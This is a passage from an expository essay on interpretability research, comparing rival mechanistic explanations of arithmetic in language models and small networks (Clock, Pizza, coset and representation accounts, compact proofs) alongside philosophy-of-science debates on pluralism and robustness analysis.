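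Other differences between explanations seem to depend on the inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix did better than the standard summary on addition and subtraction, but worse on multiplying by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65) and on dividing by 5 and rounding down (4.55 against 5.24). GPT-J also seems to represent numbers of 100 and above differently from smaller ones. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation. The evidence therefore supports the Clock for adding and subtracting small numbers, and a broader claim would need new experiments.

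The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku contribute in parallel. They also resemble the helix, since the last-digit path does the job of the ten-dial and the size path does roughly the job of the line. A natural way to unify the two explanations is "work out the remainder and the approximate size separately, then combine them". This rules out the column addition that children learn, in which the tens digit depends on a carry from the ones.

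However, the answer 98 does not rule out column addition, because carrying the 1 would also give 98 if the intervention made the model treat 36 as 39. Better evidence against it is that the size features barely changed. A more decisive experiment would make the model treat the 9 in 59 as a 0 while leaving the size estimate unchanged. Column addition would then give 36 + 50 = 86, while the two paths should give 96, the number ending in 6 that is closest to the estimate.

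Yan could read carries with probes, but this does not show that Llama adds in columns. In 36 + 59, the sum ends in 5, which is less than 6, so there must have been a carry. A model that represents the last digits of the first number and the sum has enough information to reveal the carry, even if it never uses one. Yan's evidence on when the sum appears is easier to combine with the other findings. The sum becomes readable between layers 16 and 19. Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer from layer 16 onward in Llama-3-8B, and the 28 neurons are in layer 18 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

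### What a good combination has to do

A good combination of explanations has to explain why each one succeeded on its own tests, identify where each one fails, and predict something that neither predicted alone. "Language models add with trigonometry and with heuristics" only lists two mechanisms. It does not specify which neurons do which job, or what would happen if some of them failed, so no experiment could count against it.

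The nested account of addition explains the successes well. Replacing an activation with a fitted helix works because the replacement keeps the dial positions that later neurons read. Turning off one type of heuristic hurts performance on the matching problems because it removes some of the arrows from a dial. Feucht and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they turned off only the two neurons for odd and even. The model's probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbors, which have the opposite parity.

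Each account also leaves something out. A bag of unordered rules does not explain why the patterns repeat every 2, 5 or 10, or why neurons with the same period write to the same dial. The Clock does not easily explain neurons that respond to a single range. A neuron on the hundred-dial that responds to results from 150 to 180 should also respond to results from 250 to 280. A neuron that responds only to the first range belongs to some other mechanism. Anthropic's researchers also found features that dials cannot describe, such as one for numbers that begin with 95.

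The nested account is also incomplete. When Feucht and colleagues turned off every MLP neuron in layer 18 except the 28, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, mostly on sums of two large numbers. They suspect they missed some neurons with long periods.

The new prediction is that if the 28 neurons form a general adder, Llama should answer "six months after August" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. Llama represents the months on a circle of twelve, so it could instead find the answer by moving around that circle. Feucht and colleagues tested the prediction by patching activations from "6 + 8 =" into questions about other months. The model answered "February" about as often as it normally gets such questions right. Patching in the other direction, from months to sums, produced the predicted number (or that number plus 100) in over 60% of cases, and never a month.

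The experiment also revealed where some mistakes come from. Llama often fails on questions like "twenty months after October". Among the months questions it got wrong, patching showed that it had computed the right sum (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions. The error occurred later, when the model converted the sum into a month. Neither the Clock account nor the heuristics account had predicted this.

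These results strongly support a shared adder, but give weaker support to the claim that only the dials matter. To steer the model's answers by changing the dials directly, Feucht and colleagues had to multiply the change by ten, which suggests that later layers also use other information. The results come from one model, and nobody has repeated them in GPT-J or Pythia, where the original conflict arose.

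### Philosophers on keeping several accounts

Some explanations resist combination, and philosophers of science disagree about whether this is a problem.

Sandra Mitchell defends integrative pluralism in *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism* (2003). One of her examples is the division of labor in insect colonies. One model attributes it to inherited differences in how readily insects respond to a task, and another to where each insect happens to find work. Each model describes what would happen if its factor acted alone. Biologists can keep both models, but to explain a particular colony they have to work out how the factors act together.

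Williams and colleagues cite Mitchell in arguing against a single true decomposition of a network. Her view supports keeping separate models, but it requires combining them to explain a particular case. The last-digit path and the size path can be modeled separately, but an explanation of why Claude answered 95 must include both paths and how they combine.

In *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), Hasok Chang goes further and defends an active pluralism, in which scientists cultivate several systems of practice at once rather than merely tolerate them. Each system may achieve what the others cannot, and they can borrow from one another or compete. Chang argues that chemists gave up too early on phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things gave off. Active pluralism is mainly advice about how to organize research. It is a good reason to keep funding work on both neurons and dials, but it does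 not imply that both accounts are true.

Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters take a more cautious position in *Scientific Pluralism* (2006). They hold that some phenomena may have a single complete account and others may not, and that evidence should decide which do. In their view, scientists should not assume the answer or judge methods by whether they promise a single account.

The opposing view, monism, demands a single account, and there is a practical argument for it. Kästner and Crook argue that people need to know how a system works as a whole to anticipate its behavior on new inputs, and that explanations for separate contexts do not provide this knowledge. Their example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Identifying the label as the cause does not explain why CLIP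 relied on it. Researchers who studied the network more broadly found neurons that respond to both images and written text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

Kästner and Crook accept that different people need different explanations, so they argue more against disconnected explanations than against pluralism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are closer to monism because their account has a single underlying explanation.

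In one sense, a network's weights and the arithmetic that uses them are a complete account of it. Queloz and Beckmann point out that such a description applies equally to a sound diagnosis and a ludicrous one. It does not distinguish a robust procedure from a fragile shortcut, and a doctor deciding whether to trust the model needs that distinction. Monists therefore need a single account at a level that shows such differences, and whether one exists is still an open question.

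### Incompatible models of the nucleus

Physics has two useful models of the atomic nucleus that contradict each other. The liquid drop model treats protons and neutrons like molecules in a drop, each interacting strongly with its neighbors. It explains how the energy of nuclei varies with their size, and why heavy nuclei can split. The shell model treats the same particles as moving almost independently, each in its own orbit. It explains why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 50 or 82, are unusually stable.

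In *One Phenomenon, Many Models* (2011), Margaret Morrison contrasts models of the atomic nucleus with models of turbulence, which can complement one another. The nuclear models make contradictory assumptions about what the nucleus is like, and describing them as different perspectives does not remove the contradiction. Morrison takes this as a sign that physicists lack a proper theoretical understanding of the nucleus.

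Even so, physicists have combined some of the models' predictions. In 1967 Vilen Strutinsky took the average energy of a nucleus from the drop model and added a correction from the shell model. The result explained why some heavy nuclei get stuck in a stretched shape and then split far sooner than usual, which neither model could explain alone. The combination works well for calculating energies, but it does not settle which picture of the nucleus is right. Similarly, combining two accounts of a language model may improve predictions without resolving the disagreement about the mechanism.

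### Limits on pluralism

*The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (Sticker, 2026) proposes a rule for when to accept several accounts at once. One of its main examples is the chemical bond. Quantum mechanics determines how electrons are distributed in a molecule, but not which parts of that distribution make up a bond. Chemists have four analysis methods that can give incompatible answers for the same molecule, and no further quantum mechanical calculation would resolve the disagreement.

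Sticker accepts all four, because each one completes three tasks:

1. It defines which underlying states count as the same at the higher level.
2. It measures how large each of these groups of states is. Two dice, for example, can show a total of seven in six ways but a total of two in only one.
3. It specifies which states in a group can occur, or how much weight each one gets.

Sticker calls this position constrained pluralism and contrasts it with Chang's, which on Sticker's reading accepts any useful framework. The objection to Chang's position is that a framework can predict well while leaving one of the three tasks undone, and its usefulness would not show that anything was missing. Interpretability has similar cases. For example, Yavuz's neurons could change a model's answer, but this effect did not show what information they carried.

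Sticker is right that usefulness is not enough, but the proposed conditions may be too weak for neural networks. They rule out none of the four accounts of bonding, and they do not require any experiments.

Networks leave room for this kind of pluralism. The weights determine every activation, but they don't determine which activations count as "the sum ends in 5". That depends on the mapping τ from activations to an algorithm's variables, and two teams can choose different mappings without either being wrong about the weights. Researchers can also intervene on the states they grouped together, so they can set a stricter standard than Sticker does. Each account should correctly predict the results of interventions under its own mapping. If two accounts do this and serve different purposes, researchers can keep both. Whether Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 is a different kind of question, because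 the rival accounts predict different results for the same experiment (86 and 96).

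## A worked case: networks trained on modular addition and group multiplication

Disputes about language models tend to stay open because nobody can test every input or list every algorithm that would do the job. Small networks trained on a single mathematical operation avoid both problems. With numbers below 59, for example, there are only 3,481 possible additions. Several teams have reverse-engineered networks trained on modular addition and on the related task of combining permutations, and their explanations contradicted one another on both tasks.

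### Two ways to add on a clock

In modular addition, the count starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock the modulus is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2.

Networks trained on modular addition often place the numbers on a circle. If the modulus is *p*, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With *k* = 1, consecutive numbers are next to each other, as on a clock. With a larger *k*, each step from one number to the next goes further around the circle. The network stores *a* as the coordinates (cos *wa*, sin *wa*).

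The Clock algorithm, which Kantamneni and Tegmark also proposed for language models, adds the angles. The hours 8 and 6 are at 240° and 180°. These sum to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or hour 2. A network has only the coordinates to work with, so it has to use trigonometric identities:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

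Hour 8 is the point (−0.5, −0.87) and hour 6 is (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°. Every term in the formulas multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention can compute these products because it multiplies weights computed from the tokens by values also computed from the tokens. The network then scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct.

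The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The average of hours 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), which has length 0.87 and points to 210°, halfway between them. Doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60° again.

The doubling is necessary because the averages of pairs with the same answer can point in opposite directions. For example, 11 + 3 is also 2, but the average of hours 11 and 3 points to 30°. Doubling either 30° or 210° gives 60°. The averages for any one answer all lie on a line through the center, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which give the algorithm its name.

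A network can approximately double an angle without multiplying the inputs. If the average is (*x*, *y*), then |*x*| − |*y*| is close to the horizontal coordinate of the point at twice the angle, and the same calculation on axes turned by 45° approximates the vertical coordinate. For 8 + 6, this gives the point (0.32, 0.61), which lies at about 63°, closer to hour 2 than to any other hour. A network that uses ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, can easily compute |*x*| by adding the outputs of two neurons whose inputs are *x* and −*x*.

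The two algorithms give different scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the length of the average. It is 0.87 for hours 8 and 6, which are 60° apart, and it shrinks to zero as the two numbers move toward opposite sides of the circle. The average of 8 and 2 is the center of the circle, and so is the average of 7 and 1, so the Pizza algorithm cannot distinguish their sums, 10 and 8. The Clock algorithm works as well on these pairs as on any others.

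### How to tell them apart

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary, learned attention, and the other always attended equally to both numbers, so its attention could not multiply them. Neel Nanda and others had already reported the Clock in transformers with learned attention. Zhong and colleagues agreed, but concluded from three tests that the network with fixed attention used the Pizza.

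The first measure compares the effects of small changes to each input. An algorithm that averages the inputs responds the same way to a change in either one, while in the Clock, the effect of changing one number's coordinates depends on the other number. The responses to changes in the two inputs were 99.4% similar in the network with fixed attention and 33.4% similar in the one with learned attention.

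Zhong and colleagues' second test measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, *a* − *b*, relative to how much it varies overall. They call this ratio distance irrelevance. It should be low for the Pizza, whose score depends on the difference. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with learned attention.

For the third test, they removed all but one circle. Trained networks use several circles with different frequencies, so two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer on another. With one circle left, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the two numbers. Its overall accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles. The learned-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the difference, and it reached 100% with three circles.

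Zhong and colleagues also checked how well each formula fit the scores of the fixed-attention network. With one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. We should expect a fit of about 75% even from a wrong formula. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial scores from each formula and found that the other formula explained 81% of their variance. A more informative test is to fit the Clock formula first and see how much the Pizza formula adds. It added 19 percentage points on artificial Pizza scores and at most 0.12 on the networks trained for that paper.

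Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from fixed to learned. The networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly, and wider networks switched when the attention was closer to fully learned. Some networks fell in between, perhaps because they used some circles in one way and some in the other. The comparison covers only networks that represent the numbers on clean circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained and 6 to 12% of the deeper ones.

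### One abstract algorithm for both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. The method works because 91 = 7 × 13. Each list is a coset, which here means a set of evenly spaced numbers.

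A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so it has no useful cosets. But a neuron tuned to one frequency responds to numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Numbers that are close together on one circle are usually scattered on another, so a few circles together identify the answer.

They also calculate how many circles a network needs. Suppose it uses *m* random frequencies and adds up the Clock scores from each. The correct answer then scores *m*. For a modulus *n*, it beats every other answer by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, if

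*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For *n* = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.65, so five frequencies are enough. The number needed grows with the logarithm of *n*, so making the modulus ten times larger adds only about two more.

McCracken and colleagues found this logarithmic growth in MLPs and in transformers with either fixed or learned attention. When they replaced each first-layer neuron with a simple formula, the sum of one wave in *a* and one wave in *b*, many of the networks kept full accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

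A network that had memorized a table of answers would not meet these predictions, but none of them bears on the original dispute. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures, and they deliberately leave out how the weights compute the activations. The Clock and the Pizza differ in that computation, since the Clock multiplies the inputs and the Pizza averages them. So we can't tell from the abstract algorithm whether a network with one circle left will fail on opposite numbers.

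### Does the Clock occur at all?

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by many of the same researchers, goes into this detail. The body of the paper comes closer to rejecting the Clock than to merging the two explanations, although the abstract sounds like a merger because it says that both kinds of transformer use the same algorithm.

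Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group the neurons in the first MLP layer by frequency and look at the shape that their inputs form across all 3,481 pairs of numbers. If attention has already added the angles, as in the Clock, the pairs should lie on a circle. The averages in the Pizza fill a disc. If the network instead keeps the two numbers separate, each has its own circle, and together the circles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

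They model the input to each neuron as

cos(*wa* + φ₁) + cos(*wb* + φ₂),

where the phases φ₁ and φ₂ determine which values of *a* and *b* the neuron responds to most. They prove that the shape is a disc if the two phases are the same in every neuron, and a torus if they vary independently. A network of such neurons cannot produce the Clock's circle.

They then downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues used as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. Both formed discs, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They also trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and compared the phases statistically. On their measure, the two kinds of transformer were 0.03 apart, and both were at least 0.17 away from an MLP that receives the two numbers side by side, which formed a torus. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

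The Clock is therefore rejected as an account of the first layer in favor of the Pizza's disc, with the torus as a new alternative. It is still a good description of what the whole network computes, so the explanations can be combined at that coarser level. Every network starts with two points on circles and ends with scores arranged roughly in a circle, and the paper describes this overall step with the same trigonometric identities as the Clock.

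The torus also helps explain why the earlier tests seemed to favor the Clock. The sum of the two waves in a neuron's input equals

2 cos((*w*(*a* − *b*) + φ₁ − φ₂)/2) · cos((*w*(*a* + *b*) + φ₁ + φ₂)/2).

The first cosine is the Pizza's extra factor, shifted by the difference between the phases. If the phases match, every neuron on the circle is weak for the same pairs of numbers. If the phases vary independently, different neurons are weak for different pairs, and the weaknesses average out. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with independent phases gives the correct answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

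Such a network is not weaker on pairs of opposite numbers, but it does not multiply the inputs' coordinates as the Clock does. The side-by-side MLPs had high distance irrelevance and responded differently to changes in the two inputs, so both tests would have classified them as Clocks, although they have no attention. A high score on these tests is evidence against the Pizza but does not establish the Clock, because the torus also scores high.

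The case against the Clock still has gaps. The test that compares responses to the two inputs still separated the two kinds of transformer, with scores 0.77 apart, a difference rated very strong in the paper's own table. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some first-layer neurons in the networks with learned attention have an extra term that depends directly on *a* + *b*, as in the Clock. A pure disc also does not fit the earlier result with one circle left. On a disc, pairs of opposite numbers all end up near the center, but the learned-attention network was no worse at adding them.

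The extra term may be why the network gets those pairs right. Researchers could test this by removing the term from the neurons that carry it, leaving only one circle, and measuring accuracy on nearly opposite numbers. A drop in accuracy would mean that the network needs a small Clock-like component. The current evidence is strong enough to reject a pure Clock in the first layer, but without this experiment it is not strong enough to conclude that the two kinds of transformer use the same algorithm.

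### Combining permutations

The second dispute is about a harder task. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards in five slots, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. The network receives two rearrangements and must output their combination. Mathematicians call a set of reversible operations that combine in this way a group. The numbers used in modular addition also form a group under that operation, so the two tasks are related.

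*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks trained on group multiplication solve the task with representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices has the same effect as combining the members. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them to get the matrix for the combination *ab*, and multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer *c*. The score for *c* is the trace of the final matrix, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal.

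The simplest representation uses a 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones that records which card goes to which slot. The trace then counts the cards that return to their starting slots after applying *ab* and then reversing *c*. All five return only if *c* is correct. The networks mostly use a four-dimensional version, in which the trace is one less than this count. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

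Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in a network's output scores. Keeping only that part of the scores reduced the network's loss, a measure of its error, by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but found no matrix multiplication except for a trivial one-dimensional case that tracks whether a rearrangement is odd or even. Most neurons instead seemed to check a single fact about the result, such as whether card 5 ends up in slot 1.

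In their example, a neuron adds two numbers, one for each rearrangement. The first number depends on where the first rearrangement moves card 5. The second depends on the previous slot of the card that the second rearrangement puts in slot 1. The network learns numbers that cancel when these two slots match. For example, if the first rearrangement moves card 5 to slot 2, it contributes −2.

| Second rearrangement fills slot 1 from | Contribution | Sum | Output after ReLU | Does card 5 end up in slot 1? |
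|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Slot 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Slot 4 | −2 | −4 | 0 | No |

When the neuron is active, card 5 is not in slot 1. When it is silent, the card may still be there, and a second neuron with the signs reversed covers cases like the last row. There are 25 questions of this kind, one for each pairing of card and slot, and together the answers identify the rearrangement. The rearrangements that put a given card in a given slot form a coset, so Stander and colleagues call this a coset circuit.

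They argued that most of the earlier evidence fits the coset account equally well. The trace in the representation account counts the cards that *ab* and *c* put in the same slots. A network that compares the two card by card gets the same count without multiplying any matrices, so the 84.8% does not show which method the trained network uses.

In one of their interventions on 128 networks, Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The representation account had not predicted this drop. The coset account explains it, because one neuron with the absolute value does what a pair of neurons does with ReLU.

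A later control experiment weakened this evidence. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53, which cannot use exact cosets because 53 is prime. (This is not the Wu team that debated dormant pathways.) Every intervention had the same kind of effect as before, and switching to the absolute value cut the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their success gives it little support.

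### An account that includes both

Wu and colleagues found that each neuron's weights are both combinations of the entries of a single representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had reported. Neither earlier team had explained how the neurons work together.

The combined account is easiest to picture with four cards, each represented by a corner of a tetrahedron. Rearranging the cards corresponds to rotating or reflecting the tetrahedron so that its corners change places, and the matrices of the representation perform these rotations and reflections. Five cards correspond to five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found that the networks store such sets of points and use at least one neuron for every ordered pair.

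Both earlier findings follow from this. The matrices move the points, so a neuron that tracks a point is a combination of matrix entries. Each point stands for a card, so the neuron's response depends only on where one card goes and is therefore constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that any set of weights with both properties must have this form.

For inputs *x* and *y* and a candidate answer *z*, a group of these neurons contributes

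−Σ *b* · *M b*′ · ReLU(*v* · (*b* − *b*′)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of points *b* and *b*′, *v* is a fixed direction, and *M* is the matrix for "undo *x*, do *z*, undo *y*". If *z* is correct, *M* leaves every point where it is. The product *b* · *M b*′ is then largest when *b* and *b*′ are the same point, but in that case the ReLU factor is zero. If *z* is wrong, *M* moves some points onto others. The product is then large for pairs of different points, where the ReLU factor can be positive, and the minus sign turns this into a penalty.

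A good combination should explain something that its parts did not, and this one explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Networks learn one of the representations for five cards much more often than another of the same dimension. The smallest suitable set of points has 5 members for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so the common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

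### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test than interventions, so they used one from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input.

The guarantee comes from a program called a verifier, which takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong. A verifier could meet this requirement by always returning 0%, which would be useless, or by running the network on every input, which would give the exact accuracy but be slow. A good explanation should let a verifier quickly return a high bound.

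Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and copy the number they attend to. Verifiers that used more of this explanation ran faster but gave weaker guarantees.

| Verifier | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Approximate number of operations |
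|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Checks the network's main pathways separately | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also uses details of how attention works | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The second verifier needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The guarantees weaken because a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. This is like an ablation with the most harmful replacement values.

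Wu and colleagues' verifier first constructs an idealized network that follows their explanation exactly. It calculates the correct answer's lead in this network, then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ. If the correct answer leads by 5 points and the difference can shift that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. The idealized network treats all 14,400 pairs of inputs alike, so checking one pair there is enough.

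Wu and colleagues ran their verifier on 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five cards. It took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for trying every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. A verifier based on the coset account gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% for every network. The representation account does not explain what the ReLU step does, and they could not get a useful guarantee from it either.

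The guarantees were close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit their explanation. In some, the direction *v* differed from neuron to neuron, and in others, some pairs of points had no neuron. All 100 networks had the two properties that the earlier teams had described, so the usual checks would not have revealed the difference.

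A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is weak evidence against it, because turning a verbal explanation into a verifier involves choices. Wu and colleagues accept that they may have been too pessimistic when they built the coset verifier. The coset account describes the neurons correctly but scores 0%, either because it is incomplete or because nobody has yet found a good way to use it.

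Compact proofs also help measure simplicity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend them because they measure it together with accuracy. The verifier's running time gives a common scale for explanations that use different concepts, so researchers have less need to argue about whether matrices are simpler than cosets.

### What unification leaves out

Both disputes led to a unified account. McCracken and colleagues reached theirs by removing detail until the Clock and the Pizza looked the same, whereas Wu and colleagues added detail until both earlier findings followed from one structure. Wu and colleagues' account is more detailed than either of its predecessors and so is easier to refute, as shown by the networks that did not fit it.

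Removing detail is legitimate if the question is coarse. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem predicts how many frequencies a network will learn, and that prediction does not depend on how the network combines the inputs. But the abstract account does not resolve the dispute between the original explanations. Researchers can check this by working out what the account predicts for the experiment on which those explanations disagreed. If it makes no prediction, the disagreement remains.

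The same caution applies to extending an abstraction to new tasks. McCracken and colleagues suggest that approximate cosets may explain networks trained on any group, and they cite the coset circuits for permutations as support. They treat the representation account as refuted. But Wu and colleagues found that the neurons have the structure of representations as well as cosets, so approximate cosets are unlikely to be the full explanation.

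### How much carries over to large models

Stander and colleagues note that they had every possible input, a small network, and a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly, yet they still found it hard to be confident in their conclusions. Researchers can also train hundreds of copies of a small network, which nobody can do with a frontier language model. Wu and colleagues did this and learned that their account was right for only about half of the copies.

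Some findings seem to carry over, such as the circles that Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition. But those circles suit decimal numbers, while the small networks use whatever frequencies they happen to learn. Llama also matches a simple algorithm less closely. At the layer where Feucht and colleagues studied its addition neurons, interchange intervention accuracy for plain addition was only about 60%, which they read as a sign that the model has already partly merged the two numbers. Queloz and Beckmann warn that calling such a mechanism "a circuit" suggests one self-contained device, when it is several interacting parts.

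Compact proofs are harder to transfer to larger models. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors are the main obstacle. These errors may nearly cancel, but a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they add up, and that total grows quickly as the errors pass through more components. Their guarantee had already dropped to 70% in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. In a model with dozens of layers, the same approach would probably guarantee nothing unless researchers first explained far more of the model than they can now.

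The experimental lessons are easier to apply. Two tests that separated the Clock from the Pizza could not identify the Clock, because nobody had yet considered the torus. For a language model, the list of candidates is almost certainly incomplete, so one explanation's failure on a test is only weak evidence for its rival. At any scale, researchers can also repeat an intervention on a network that cannot use the proposed algorithm, as Wu and colleagues did with addition modulo 53. For a large model, an unrelated task could serve as the control, much as in Li and Subramani's comparisons of circuits across tasks.

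## What agreement between independent explanations can prove

Agreement between methods can mislead, though researchers usually trust a finding more when several methods lead to it. In the dispute over modular addition, for example, two tests supported the Clock, but a network with a torus would have passed both.

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about what agreement proves. Most of their cases come from ecology and climate science, where researchers compare simplified models of systems they cannot take apart.

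### Truth from independent lies

All usable models of animal populations contain false assumptions, so it is often unclear whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins advised building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give the same result, it probably does not depend on any single simplification.

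The philosopher William Wimsatt extended this idea to the whole of science in a 1981 essay, reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012). For Wimsatt, something is robust if it stays the same across several at least partly independent ways of detecting or deriving it. We trust that a table is real because we can see its edges and feel them in the same place.

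Wimsatt supports this with a calculation. Suppose each step in an argument has a 5% chance of being wrong. A ten-step argument is then free of errors about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). But if three such arguments lead to the same conclusion and their errors are independent, all three contain an error about 6% of the time (0.4³). Several imperfect arguments can therefore support a conclusion better than a single careful one.

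Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, describes the practice more exactly, using models of predators and prey. The simplest has two equations:

d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*

*V* is the number of prey and *P* the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate *r*, predators die at rate *m*, *a* measures how quickly predators catch prey, and *b* measures how well they turn prey into offspring. Both populations rise and fall forever, around averages of *m*/(*ab*) prey and *r*/*a* predators. The ratio of average predators to average prey is therefore *rb*/*m*. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so prey become more numerous relative to predators. Ecologists call this the Volterra principle.

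If the model also limits the prey to a maximum population *K*, the endless cycles disappear. The ratio becomes *r*(*abK* − *m*)/(*aKm*), which still falls when *r* goes down and *m* goes up. The Volterra principle therefore holds without the simplification that the cycles depended on. Weisberg divides the analysis into four steps.

1. Find a result that a varied set of models has in common. Here, a general pesticide favors the prey.
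2. Find the structure that produces the result in each model. Here, the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey.
3. Translate the mathematics into a claim about the world: other things being equal, a pesticide will favor the prey in any system with this structure.
4. Change the conditions to find out what breaks the connection.

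The result is a conditional statement, so to apply it to the fish in a particular lake, a biologist still has to show that the lake has the structure and that nothing else interferes. According to Weisberg, the analysis identifies such statements but does not confirm them. Their support comes from the earlier success of this kind of mathematics in describing populations.

Three of the accounts of addition in language models also describe parts of the model that track a number's last digit. If a model has such parts, disturbing them should produce an answer with the wrong last digit but about the right size. Claude's answer of 98 instead of 95 fits this. Someone studying another model would still have to show that it has these parts.

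### How twelve models agreed on a mistake

Wimsatt also warned of pseudo-robustness, where methods that look independent agree because they share a flaw. His example is group selection, the idea that evolution can favor a trait because groups whose members have it do better than other groups. By the late 1970s biologists had published twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles and found that group selection had strong effects, often overwhelming selection among individuals in the opposite direction.

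Wade reexamined the models and found five assumptions that many of them shared. Every model made at least three, and five models made all of them. Each assumption was unrealistic and made group selection look weaker. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups, although differences in reproduction usually have a much larger effect on evolution.

Wimsatt traces the bias to a common habit of treating a group as just a collection of individuals. The bias did not come from what the modelers hoped to find, since some of them were sympathetic to group selection.

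In Soler and colleagues' volume, Wimsatt warns against a mistake in biology: attributing to a gene or a neuron what belongs to a larger system. Interpretability researchers may make a similar mistake, because attention heads and neurons are easy to pick out by many methods and so seem natural places to locate a function. Three methods that all score heads one at a time can agree that a certain head detects repeated names, even if the detection depends on several heads working together. Their agreement would show that the head matters, but it would not be good evidence that the head detects repeated names alone.

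### Agreement among measurements and agreement among models

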